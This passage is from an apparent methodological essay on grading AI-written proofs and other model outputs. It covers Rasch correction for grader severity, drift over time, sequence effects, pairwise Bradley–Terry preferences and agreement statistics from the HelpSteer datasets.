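The model in this form assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which can be badly wrong for a proof rubric. When the same graders score the same criteria, a Rasch model's estimate of quality depends only on the total score. The invalid proof with scores of 3, 0, 3 and 3 and the valid, terse one with 2, 3, 3 and 1 both total 9, so they would receive the same estimate. Correcting for severity cannot fix this, because the rubric still lets clarity make up for false logic. A project can avoid the problem by estimating the quality of the logic separately.

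Scores on different criteria must also be independent once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. A halo effect breaks this assumption, because one mistaken impression then counts as several pieces of evidence, which makes the margins of error too small.

A grader's severity also has to be the same for every criterion. Eckes applied the many-facet Rasch model to the writing and speaking sections of TestDaF, a German language test, and found that graders differed strongly in severity and were considerably less consistent across criteria than across examinees. For example, a grader may be strict about missing steps but lenient about notation. Larger projects can estimate a separate severity for each grader on each criterion, but this takes more data.

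Finally, the Rasch model estimates each grader's severity relative to the other graders. Analysts usually set the average severity to 0, so if every grader is too generous, the estimates will not show it. Only responses with trustworthy scores from outside the group can reveal an error that all the graders share.

### A correction that changed the ranking of models

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on summaries of news articles that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study. In the data, 15 trained graders gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. The others included human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Graders scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7, so the rubric combined separate criteria with a holistic score.

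Each of 371 summaries had scores from at least two graders. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to skewed scores, since most graders gave many 7s and seldom used the lower end of the scale.

The accuracy scores matched exactly in 68.5% of cases but were within one point in only 77.4%. The rubric may explain why so many disagreements were larger than a point. It capped accuracy at 5 if a summary contained even one small detail that was not in the article, so a grader who missed the detail could give a 7 when a grader who noticed it could give at most a 5.

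Three graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe ones, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. The correction then changed the order of the models:

| Method | Order of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Average of the raw scores | T5, then a model trained on human-written news summaries, then a model trained on human feedback |
| Statistical model without graders | T5, then the model trained on human feedback, then the one trained on news summaries |
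| Many-facet Rasch model | Two models trained on human feedback, then T5 and the one trained on news summaries |

After the correction, the two models trained on human feedback also ranked above the human-written summaries. Rater 10 and other severe graders were among those who scored the leading model, which would explain why its raw average was too low.

Severity may not explain the whole change. The order had already shifted in the second row, before the analysis included information about graders. Most graders also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, which should have given every source a similar mix of severe and lenient graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each source because they could not estimate one with source as another facet. Separate fits can have different zero points, so quality can be safely compared across them only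 if something links their scales.

The true order is also unknown, so the study cannot show that the corrected ranking is better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, not a definitive analysis, and say that confirming them would require a larger sample with more criteria. The study shows that a reasonable change in how analysts treat graders can change which model comes first.

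They also suggest flagging graders whose severity or centrality falls outside the middle 95% of the group. In a small team, this rule tends to flag the most extreme graders even if everyone is grading well. A fixed limit, such as a quarter of a point from the agreed scores, is more useful.

### Agreement on a scale that does not work

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the same kind of model to compare AI graders with people. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten items, from general disrespect to calls for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments from the same collection, and Sachdeva and Boudol kept the quality and difficulty values from the human ratings fixed while they estimated each language model's severity. If a grader joins a project late and scores responses whose quality the project has already estimated, the project can likewise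 place the grader's severity on the existing scale without changing earlier results.

Across a wider set of 33 language models, severity rose with general capability, with a correlation of 0.52. Severe graders in this study were those that needed stronger evidence to mark a comment as hateful. Projects that use AI graders should expect a new version to differ in severity, even if the instructions stay the same.

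Another fault was that the AI graders' thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. Each higher score should require more of what the scale measures. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for violence was 0.758, which would usually pass as good agreement. The equivalent on a proof rubric would be graders moving straight from 1 to 3 as proofs improve, so that 2 is never the most likely score. Merging two levels or rewriting their descriptions may help.

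Rasch researchers traditionally treat such a misfit as information about the rubric or the graders, rather than adding terms to the statistical model until it fits. This is sensible for a grading project, because a more flexible model could hide the fact that graders don't know what a score of 2 means.

### How much graders drift

A single severity figure for each grader is also accurate only if severity stays constant. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated graders' severity in five successive periods while they scored an essay for the Golden State Examination. Severe and lenient graders both drifted toward the mean.

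If a grader's severity changes over time, correcting all their scores by the same amount can introduce errors. Suppose a grader scores 0.6 points too low at first and 0.2 points too low at the end. Adding the average of 0.4 to every score leaves early responses 0.2 points too low and late ones 0.2 points too high. If the early responses come mostly from one model and the late ones mostly from another, the corrected scores will contain a false difference of up to 0.4 points between the models.

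During the scoring, team leaders received feedback about severity and passed it on to their graders. Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare these graders with a group that received no feedback, but the comparison failed, probably because the feedback had also influenced the other group's leaders. The study therefore does not show whether feedback works.

A 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, *Changes in the severity of marking*, compared graders with an expert panel in a 2008 writing test for schools. On the shorter of two tasks, new graders began 0.9 marks below the experts and experienced graders began 0.4 below. By the fifth check, new graders had become more lenient by half a mark and experienced graders by a quarter, bringing both groups closer to the experts. Most other changes were not statistically significant. The shift toward leniency improved the examination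 marking, but in a comparison of two models it would penalize whichever model the new graders read first.

*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) also studied drift in the grading of English essays. According to *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, it found that novices, experienced graders and team leaders were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time, but that individual graders' accuracy varied considerably. The second paper found much the same in an American testing program. The graders as a group did not become more or less accurate, but individuals varied from day to day, and evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts. The group average can therefore stay steady while individual graders change in opposite directions.

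Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, studied drift over a longer period, across three consecutive rounds of a test used in several American states. Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable. Graders became slightly more severe on short English answers, while on essays they became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait. The net effect on students was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points, according to *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by the researchers' employer, Measurement Incorporated.

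### Whether earlier responses affect later scores

Drift can also happen within a single session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, review three earlier studies of practical medical examinations. Scores rose by 0.88% per station over ten stations in one study, fell by 0.14% per station in another, and showed no general trend in the third. None of these studies could rule out that the students had changed instead of the examiners.

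Yeates and colleagues tested for drift by inserting the same videos of students at different points in an examination. Examiners gave the videos an average score of 19.9 when they appeared early and 18.6 when they appeared late, on a scale from 6 to 27. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become more severe. An analysis of all the scores from the examination had found no drift, perhaps because the live performances varied too much for a small change to show. Inserting fixed responses at different points in the sequence is therefore a more sensitive test for drift than looking for a trend in ordinary scores.

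In the same study, Yeates and colleagues looked for a contrast effect, in which a response scores worse after good ones and better after bad ones, and found none. Earlier experiments had typically found moderate contrast effects, and in one of them the effect accounted for a 31% difference in pass-or-fail decisions for borderline candidates. Examiners in the Yeates study had prompts specific to each task and knew the correct diagnosis in advance, which may have given them a firmer standard than the previous candidate. If so, a detailed rubric and a reference solution may also protect proof graders from the contrast effect.

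The opposite effect, assimilation, pulls a score toward those before it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found it in 146,727 scores that 88 Chinese graders gave to English essays over five days. The graders received the essays in random order. On a 20-point scale, an essay that followed nine high-scoring ones received about 1.8 points more than a comparable essay that followed none. Having nine high-scoring predecessors was rare, but an essay with four still received about 0.6 points more than an essay with one. The effect ranged from almost zero to 4.5 points across individual graders, and experienced graders were less susceptible. Temporary leniency could also explain some of the pattern, since a grader who is lenient for an hour will score both the earlier and the later essays too high.

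If graders read each model's responses in a separate block, assimilation would exaggerate the differences between models, while a contrast effect would shrink them. Suppose 60% of a strong model's responses and 20% of a weak model's earn high scores. An assimilation effect the size of the one in China would then widen the gap between the models by about 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.7 points on the 20-point scale.

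### Why short-term graders may drift more

The reassuring results come mostly from large testing programs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that these programs train and calibrate large pools of graders, many of whom do the work for years. AI developers often hire graders through crowdsourcing sites or hire experts temporarily, and these groups may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated.

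A change in one grader's severity affects the average score much less in a large pool than in a small one. If graders share the work equally and one becomes a full point more severe, the average falls by 0.2 points in a pool of five, but by less than 0.001 points in a pool of 1,329. In a large pool, other graders' opposite changes will also cancel some of the shift.

The graders in the English writing test knew that someone was checking their marks and that they could lose the job for poor work. Temporary graders may have no such incentive. They may also spend the whole project in the early phase, when the new graders in England changed twice as much as the experienced ones. The small effect in the American tests applies to students' final results, which probably included questions that needed no human grading. In a typical proof project, the whole score comes from graders, so drift affects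 all of it.

Mathematics may be an exception, because its scoring was stable across years and a proof's validity is less a matter of taste than an essay's quality. But the students' answers were short, and graders of research proofs have to decide which omissions are serious. Their standard for this could shift over months, for example if better models lead them to expect more detail.

### How drift can look like progress

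AI developers usually grade a new model after the old one, often months later. Suppose both models write equally good proofs, and graders passed 50% of the old model's responses in March. By June, the same graders have become more lenient by half a logit. They pass 62% of the new model's responses, and the developer reports a gain of 12 percentage points.

A significance test would probably support this conclusion. With 200 independent responses from each model, a difference between 50% and 62% has a *p*-value of about 0.01. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test cannot distinguish better proofs from more lenient graders. Drift toward severity could hide a real improvement. A change of staff between March and June would have the same effect as drift, even if no individual grader changed. People who choose between two responses instead of scoring them can also change over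 time.

### Preventing and correcting drift

The best protection against drift is to give each grader every model's responses to a problem in the same period, in random order and without the models' names. Drift, contrast and assimilation then affect all the models about equally. This protects the comparison between models, but all the success rates will still be too high if every grader becomes more lenient.

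To detect this, the project can insert anchor responses without telling the graders which ones they are. In the American program described in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, anchor responses made up 5% of the work, and two graders independently scored another 15% of responses. A small project needs a larger share of anchor responses, because at 5% a grader who reads 40 proofs a week would see only two. If the grader's scores typically differ from the agreed ones by 0.6 points, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 0.8 points with two anchor responses and about 0.4 with nine. If ten graders score two each and their errors are independent, the project can detect a shift of about 0.26 points in the whole group.

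Borderline anchor responses are the most informative about a grader's severity, because even a severe grader passes an excellent proof. The project should also replace anchor responses regularly, since a mathematician who remembers an unusual proof will probably remember the score too.

Shuffling is impossible when the new model did not exist during the earlier grading. The project should then regrade some of the old model's responses, mixed in with the new ones. Many programs select equal numbers of responses from each old score for regrading, but *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows with simulated data that an ordinary before-and-after test on such a sample can indicate drift where none exists.

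For example, suppose 80% of proofs are valid and graders judge 90% of proofs correctly in both periods. They pass 74% of the proofs the first time. The project then regrades 50 that passed and 50 that failed.

| Proofs selected | Passed the first time | Expected to pass the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that passed | 50 | 44 |
| 50 that failed | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 50 | 61 |

The graders are exactly as strict as before, but they seem more lenient because many of the failed proofs were valid ones that a grader had wrongly rejected, and most of those pass on a second reading. Selecting 74 proofs that passed and 26 that failed, in proportion to the original scores, removes this apparent change because the expected number of passes is 74 both times.

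When one score is rare, a proportional sample may contain too few examples of it. Donoghue and Sgammato's alternative uses second scores from the original period. In this example, a second grader in March would have passed about 35% of the proofs that the first grader failed. If graders in June pass 50% of such proofs, they have probably become more lenient. In the simulations, the comparison produced few false alarms however the researchers selected the responses, but it often missed moderate drift in samples of 50. It also requires some double grading at the start, before anyone knows whether drift will be a problem. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when comparing human scores with an automated grader's.

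Using anchor and regraded responses, the coordinator can chart each grader's average difference from the agreed scores week by week. Ten graders over eight weeks produce 80 points. Investigating every point more than two standard errors from zero would lead to about four false alarms, while a limit of three standard errors would produce a false alarm in only about one such project in five. The chart should also show the spread of each grader's scores, because a grader who starts giving mostly middle scores may keep the same average. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) presents statistics for this purpose and uses a many-facet Rasch approach to look for changes in accuracy and in the use of score levels in an Advanced Placement English examination.

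If a grader's severity has clearly shifted, the next step is retraining. The coordinator should first read the grader's reasons, since someone who now regards a missing step as minor needs different help from someone who is tired and overlooking errors. Feedback should refer to specific anchor responses, because telling graders only that they have been too severe may make them too lenient. The coordinator should also check for differences between teams. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* cites an English study in which differences between training teams accounted for 8% to 16% of the variation in accuracy. A leader who misreads the rubric can shift a whole team's grading, and comparing its members with each other would not reveal the problem. Because retraining changes severity on purpose, the project should record its date, avoid scheduling it between grading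 one model and grading another, and regrade doubtful responses from the preceding period.

Statistical correction is the last resort because it depends on the overlap and assumptions described above. If severity has changed, the Rasch model needs a separate value for each grader in each period, and each period needs its own shared responses. Corrected scores are also not necessarily more valid. In *Examining rater effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System*, 13 observers rated 77 teachers and differed significantly in severity, but adjusting for this did not strengthen the ratings' relations with other measures. Projects should publish both raw and corrected results, and collect more grades if the two sets of results rank different AI models first.

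Correcting for severity also adds uncertainty. In the example with the lenient and severe graders, model A's false lead was 0.6 times the gap in severity. If the project estimates that gap from 16 shared responses, with a standard error of 0.2 points, the correction has a standard error of 0.12 points and a 95% margin of about 0.24 points. If each grader had read half of each model's responses, the project would have needed neither the correction nor the extra margin.

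## Choosing between scores and pairwise preferences

A project can avoid most of the trouble with severity by asking graders which of two responses is better instead of asking for scores. This pairwise judgment is a holistic method, because the grader weighs all the criteria mentally and records one result. That result describes the pair and not either response, so the project needs a statistical model to turn many choices into a scale. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a quality θ and sets the probability that a grader prefers A to B at:

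1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A lead of 1 in quality gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Software searches for the quality values that best explain the choices, as it does for the many-facet Rasch model.

Graders do not have to compare every pair. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time. If A wins much less often than that, a single scale does not describe the graders' choices well.

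The probabilities depend only on differences in quality, so adding the same amount to every θ leaves them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no pass mark. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts compared AI-written research plans and preferred the newly trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. This corresponds to a difference in θ of about 0.85, but it doesn't show how many of the plans would have worked.

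The lack of a fixed zero also matters in training, where a reward model learns to predict human judgments and then scores another model's responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that when a reward model is trained on pairwise choices using the Bradley–Terry model, its scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. A proof that scores 2 on one problem may be worse than a proof that scores 1 on another.

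### What cancels within a pair

If a grader's severity ρ lowers the apparent quality of everything that person reads, it disappears from the comparison:

(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

A model can appear to be ahead of another only because a lenient grader scored most of its responses. This would not happen if graders compared one response from each model.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows both the value and the limits of correcting scores instead. The main data came from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj estimated an offset, which is how high the person scores in general, and a slope, which is how far the person spreads the scores. Some people had given only a few scores, so the method pulls uncertain estimates toward the group's average. The weight on a person's own estimate is:

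variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance of the estimate)

The correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. But the share of response pairs that the predictions ordered correctly stayed at 68.34%, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope cannot change which of two responses scores higher. The correction can therefore help only projects that use the scores themselves, not just their order.

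Differences in what graders value do not cancel out. The table compares two proofs. One is invalid but clear, with 0 for logic and 3 for clarity, and the other is valid but terse, with 3 for logic and 1 for clarity.

| Grader's weights for logic and clarity | Invalid, clear proof | Valid, terse proof | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | Valid proof |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | Invalid proof |
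| 0.3 and 0.7, and one point more severe | 1.1 | 0.6 | Invalid proof |

Pooling pairwise choices can hide conflicts between graders. If one grader ranks three proofs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three graders prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three proofs the same quality, although none of the graders thinks they are equal.

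### Pairwise judgment in education research

*Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts* (2022) compared pairwise, holistic and analytic judgments of 130 texts written by Belgian eleventh-graders. For the pairwise judgments, 132 university students each compared 20 pairs of texts. A researcher and a language teacher gave the holistic and analytic scores. They first scored their general impression of each text from 0 to 10 without a rubric, then gave points for elements of an argument such as claims, counterarguments and rebuttals.

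| Method | Reliability | Variation in scores explained by text length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.83 | 28.9% |
| Holistic | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Analytic | 0.98 | 2.6% |

The reliability figure for pairwise judgment is far higher than the one for holistic scoring, but it pools a large number of judgments. If the holistic figure of 0.48 describes a single grader, the average of five such graders would have a reliability of about 0.82. Scoring every text five times would take fewer than 1,000 readings, whereas the students made about 2,640 comparisons of two texts each. The analytic rubric's 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because the rubric mainly rewards texts for including certain elements, which graders can identify without judging the quality of the content.

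The pairwise results depended most on length. Unreliable scores are harder to predict, so a fairer comparison divides each percentage by the reliability of the scores, which gives about 35%, 18% and 3%. The researchers suggest that length is the first thing a grader notices when two texts appear together. The students may also have cared more about length than the two other graders did. Either way, the risk is serious for model-written proofs, because some models write far longer proofs than others and a hurried grader could easily mistake a long proof for a complete one.

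The three methods often ranked different texts highest. Each method's top fifth contained 26 texts, but only seven texts were in all three.

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, used pairwise judgment on a subject closer to model reasoning. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. Then 29 mathematicians made 1,941 comparisons of the explanations without a rubric. Ten people who had not studied mathematics past the age of 16 made another 1,740.

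The mathematicians' scale had a reliability of 0.83, and the other group's had 0.66. Davies and colleagues also split each group of judges at random into two halves, built a scale from each half, and correlated the two scales. The typical correlation was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the others. Each of these scales used half the judgments, and the standard adjustment for this raises the correlations to 0.81 and 0.56. The first measure of reliability was therefore about right for the mathematicians but somewhat too high for the others, which is a good reason to report both measures.

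Experts can evidently share a standard that nobody has written down, and the mathematicians' standard covered more than good prose. On their scale, explanations by other mathematicians averaged 1.23 and those by students −0.43, so a typical mathematician's explanation would beat a typical student's about 84% of the time. The best predictor of a high position was a reference to argument or a chain of reasoning, which appeared in 80% of mathematicians' explanations and 21% of students'.

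But these responses were explanations of what a proof is, not proofs. The mathematicians typically took 10.6 seconds per comparison, far too little time to check an argument. If each response were a proof that took half an hour to read, and graders reread both proofs for every comparison, the 1,941 comparisons would take 1,941 hours. Giving each of the 175 responses two independent scores would take 175 hours.

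### How often graders prefer the same response

An early figure comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022. Its labelers, as OpenAI called its graders, agreed on about 73% of pairs. If one response in each pair is better, and each labeler independently picks it with probability *p*, then:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73, so *p* ≈ 0.84

On these assumptions, the majority choice of three labelers would be right about 93% of the time.

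Later projects published more detail. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had about 1,000 people score chatbot responses on five attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct choices between the same responses, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected choices on 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the individual judgments in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four graders. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

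| Data | What graders recorded | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | A choice, with ties allowed | 0.27 | Not given |
| HelpSteer2 | Two helpfulness scores, which the researchers subtracted | 0.39 | Not given |
| HelpSteer2 | A choice, without ties | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 | A choice, without ties | Not given | 0.89 |

Filtering accounts for much of the high agreement in the last column. The researchers kept the three most similar choices for each pair and removed the pair if even those three differed too much. For HelpSteer2, they also removed pairs whose average choice showed no preference. This kind of filter can produce agreement even from random choices. At least three of any five coin tosses match, so keeping the three most similar would always give perfect agreement. The unfiltered figure is a better guide to how closely two new graders would agree.

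HelpSteer2's graders agreed more on direct choices than on choices inferred from their scores, although the two samples may not match exactly. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a similar difference for images. At least four of five people agreed on 65.6% of pairs, but gave the same rating from 1 to 5 to only 23.1% of single images. Converting the ratings into choices raised agreement from 23.1% to 52.7%, so most of the gap arose because choices had three possible answers and ratings had five. A smaller difference remained, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for converted ratings.

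Pairwise choices can also separate responses that get the same score. When two HelpSteer2 responses had equal helpfulness scores, graders still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences are probably due to chance. Three people choosing at random will all pick the same response a quarter of the time, and with five people, at least three will always pick the same one. The filter would count either result as a preference.

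Asking graders how much better one response is brings back some of the problems of a scale. In HelpSteer3, one company's graders mostly called the winner "better", while another company's results clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their graders differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier. The order of the responses can matter too. HelpSteer2's graders preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because stronger models more often supplied the second. Giving each pair to different graders in both orders would show whether the order or the stronger models caused this gap.

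### Which qualities decide the choice

HelpSteer2 records ratings for both separate attributes and overall helpfulness, so it shows which attributes graders agreed on and which tended to accompany a high overall score.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
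| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The final figures came after better instructions, the removal of unreliable graders and heavy filtering, which together excluded about half of all judgments. Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every response was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so graders had little to distinguish.

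Correctness almost determined the overall helpfulness score here, with a correlation of 0.943. In the original HelpSteer data, which came from weaker models, that correlation was 0.85, and coherence correlated with helpfulness more strongly than it does here, at 0.63. As responses became uniformly coherent, graders' overall judgments came to depend more on correctness. However, the same people gave both scores, so a halo effect may have raised the 0.943 correlation.

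HelpSteer3 instructed graders to put correctness above clarity and to use length only to break ties. Graders were also told to weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. For example, a response that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that gets only the winner wrong. The same rule suits proofs, where one false lemma can matter more than five notation errors.

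Graders wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of these justifications, and in 62.4% for science and mathematics. Words about length or detail appeared in 31.2%, even though these qualities were supposed only to break ties. But these words included "detailed" and "thorough", which a grader might also use to praise completeness.

Zhang and colleagues studied why graders preferred opposite responses, excluding pairs with only slight preferences or ties. Such conflicts occurred in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The table shows the main causes the researchers identified by hand, and one pair can have several.

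| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than graders' mistakes. That is plausible for these data, which included a request for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". But the researchers had to judge what caused the disagreements, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. A difference in length between two responses is easy to see, for example, but may not be why graders disagreed. Few of these causes apply to a proof's validity, so mistakes would probably account for a much larger share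 of disagreements about proofs.

### Error, or a difference in values

Researchers who take a majority vote usually treat disagreement as error around one right answer. Others argue that it often reflects real differences between people. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) allows for both. It traces disagreement to the material, the task and the graders, and separates systematic from random variation. An agreement rate alone does not show which kind of variation is present, and InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate has at least three possible explanations.

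| Possible explanation of 73% agreement | How often a grader would repeat the same choice | What a majority vote finds |
|---|---|---|
| Every grader picks the better response 84% of the time | 73% | Usually the better response |
| 84% of graders share one standard, and 16% consistently hold the opposite one | 100% | The more common standard |
| Graders all agree on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest | 73% | The better response when the difference is clear, and chance otherwise |

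Asking graders to judge some pairs again would show whether the second explanation is right. Having many graders judge the same pairs would distinguish the first from the third. Graders would split about 84 to 16 on every pair under the first explanation, but under the third they would agree unanimously on some pairs and divide evenly on others.

Three papers from 2026 approach the dispute differently, and only one reports data. That paper, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), questions whether graders have stable preferences. It identifies 683 cases in the PRISM data set in which one person rated identical or very similar exchanges, and in about 20% of these the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second data set, PluriHarms,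 people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by their likely cause. They attributed 57% to people who had no real opinion, 32% to opinions that people formed on the spot, 9% to confusion about the task, and 2% to genuine but unsettled views. They separated the first two groups partly by the content of the exchanges, which helps explain why all the inconsistent ratings of generic greetings ended up in the "no real opinion" group.

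Removing the most inconsistent graders reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, because those graders tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

These data are ratings. Choices may be more stable, because a person who uses lower numbers on one day could still prefer the same response every time. But choices and ratings can also rank options differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating.

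*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a framework without new data. It distinguishes three roles for graders, because the meaning of their disagreement depends on which role they have. Graders may extend the designers' own judgments to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about something, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public.

| Graders' role | Who should grade | What disagreement usually means |
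|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgments | People who can apply the designers' standard | Error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | A real variety of views |
| Authority to decide | A representative sample | A conflict that needs a fair procedure |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another possible source of disagreement and a way to test for it, also without data of their own. They suggest that stress or distress during the work may change what graders reward. If it only made people harsher, the change would cancel within a pair. It would not cancel if tired graders became relatively more favorable to one kind of response. Suppose graders prefer a careful proof to a smooth but flawed one 70% of the time when rested and 40%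 when exhausted. If 60% of the choices come from exhausted graders, the careful proof wins only 52% of the time:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52

Collecting a million more choices under the same conditions would give the same 52% more precisely. Shared working conditions can also lead graders to make similar errors, so high agreement would not rule out shared errors. Pairwise judgment therefore protects against changes in how severely graders score, but not against changes in what they value.

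### Validity, permitted gaps and clarity

Graders of a proof take on several of Coyne's roles at once. Whether a step follows is a matter of fact, so experts who disagree about it cannot all be right. How large a gap a proof may leave is partly a convention, and graders should apply the designers' policy even if they would have chosen another. Clarity depends on the reader, so a specialist may prefer a short proof and a student may prefer a long one without either being mistaken.

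Coyne recommends splitting judgments into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role, which is in effect an argument for an analytic rubric. An overall preference mixes the dimensions, and nobody can separate them afterward. *Helpful or Safe?* describes this loss in UltraFeedback, a data set in which an AI model scored responses on four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. A widely used version reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected response, so its users can't reweight the qualities as they could with the original scores.

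Even for validity, which has a right answer, a majority vote may be a poor way to find it. Graders of proofs often disagree because one of them has overlooked an error. If each of three graders independently has a 60% chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it 65% of the time, but at least one grader will notice it 94% of the time. A grader who identifies a false step should therefore outweigh two who saw nothing wrong, once someone has confirmed the error.

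Filtering by agreement does the opposite. If two of five graders notice a fatal error and the other three prefer the flawed proof, keeping the three most similar choices discards the two correct ones. The filtered data would show complete agreement on the flawed proof. The fluent errors discussed earlier make this more likely, because several graders may overlook the same one.

Disagreement about clarity needs different treatment. If the goal is proofs that most mathematicians find readable, the project can report the share of mathematicians who preferred each one. If the proofs are for students, students should judge them. Pairwise choices work well for judging clarity when both proofs are valid, because graders can often say which is easier to follow even if they would give both the same score.

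### Why a choice between two invalid proofs says little

The grader who compared the two solutions about 8191 recorded only "second better", although both solutions fail. The same entry could describe an adequate proof followed by a brilliant one, or nonsense followed by a valid proof.

| First proof | Second proof | Recorded preference | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, clumsy | Valid, elegant | Second better | Both pass |
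| Invalid | Valid | Second better | Only the second passes |
| Invalid, no useful idea | Invalid, one useful idea | Second better | Both fail |

Both proofs in a pair are often incorrect. About 43% of the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* were labeled correct, so in randomly chosen pairs both proofs would be incorrect about 32% of the time (0.57²) and both correct about 18%. A grader could choose by validity alone in only the remaining half. That share is even smaller when both proofs answer the same problem, because both tend to fail on hard problems and succeed on easy ones.

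Bradley–Terry training raises the predicted reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in the same way whether the chosen proof is valid or both proofs are invalid. If graders usually choose the more polished of two invalid proofs, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to polish on the problems where it matters most that the model learn what a valid argument requires.

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both let graders who were comparing two responses answer that neither was valid. Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from HelpSteer2's preference data, and HelpSteer3 dropped the whole pair if even one grader gave that answer. These exclusions are sensible for data meant only to show which response people prefer. In a project that grades proofs, they would remove many of the hardest problems and make the models look better than they are. If models solve 20% of the problems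 and their successes are independent, both proofs fail in 64% of pairs.

Graders can avoid this loss by recording a verdict on each proof before they choose between them. If both fail, the choice can still show which attempt is the better starting point, without counting either as a proof.
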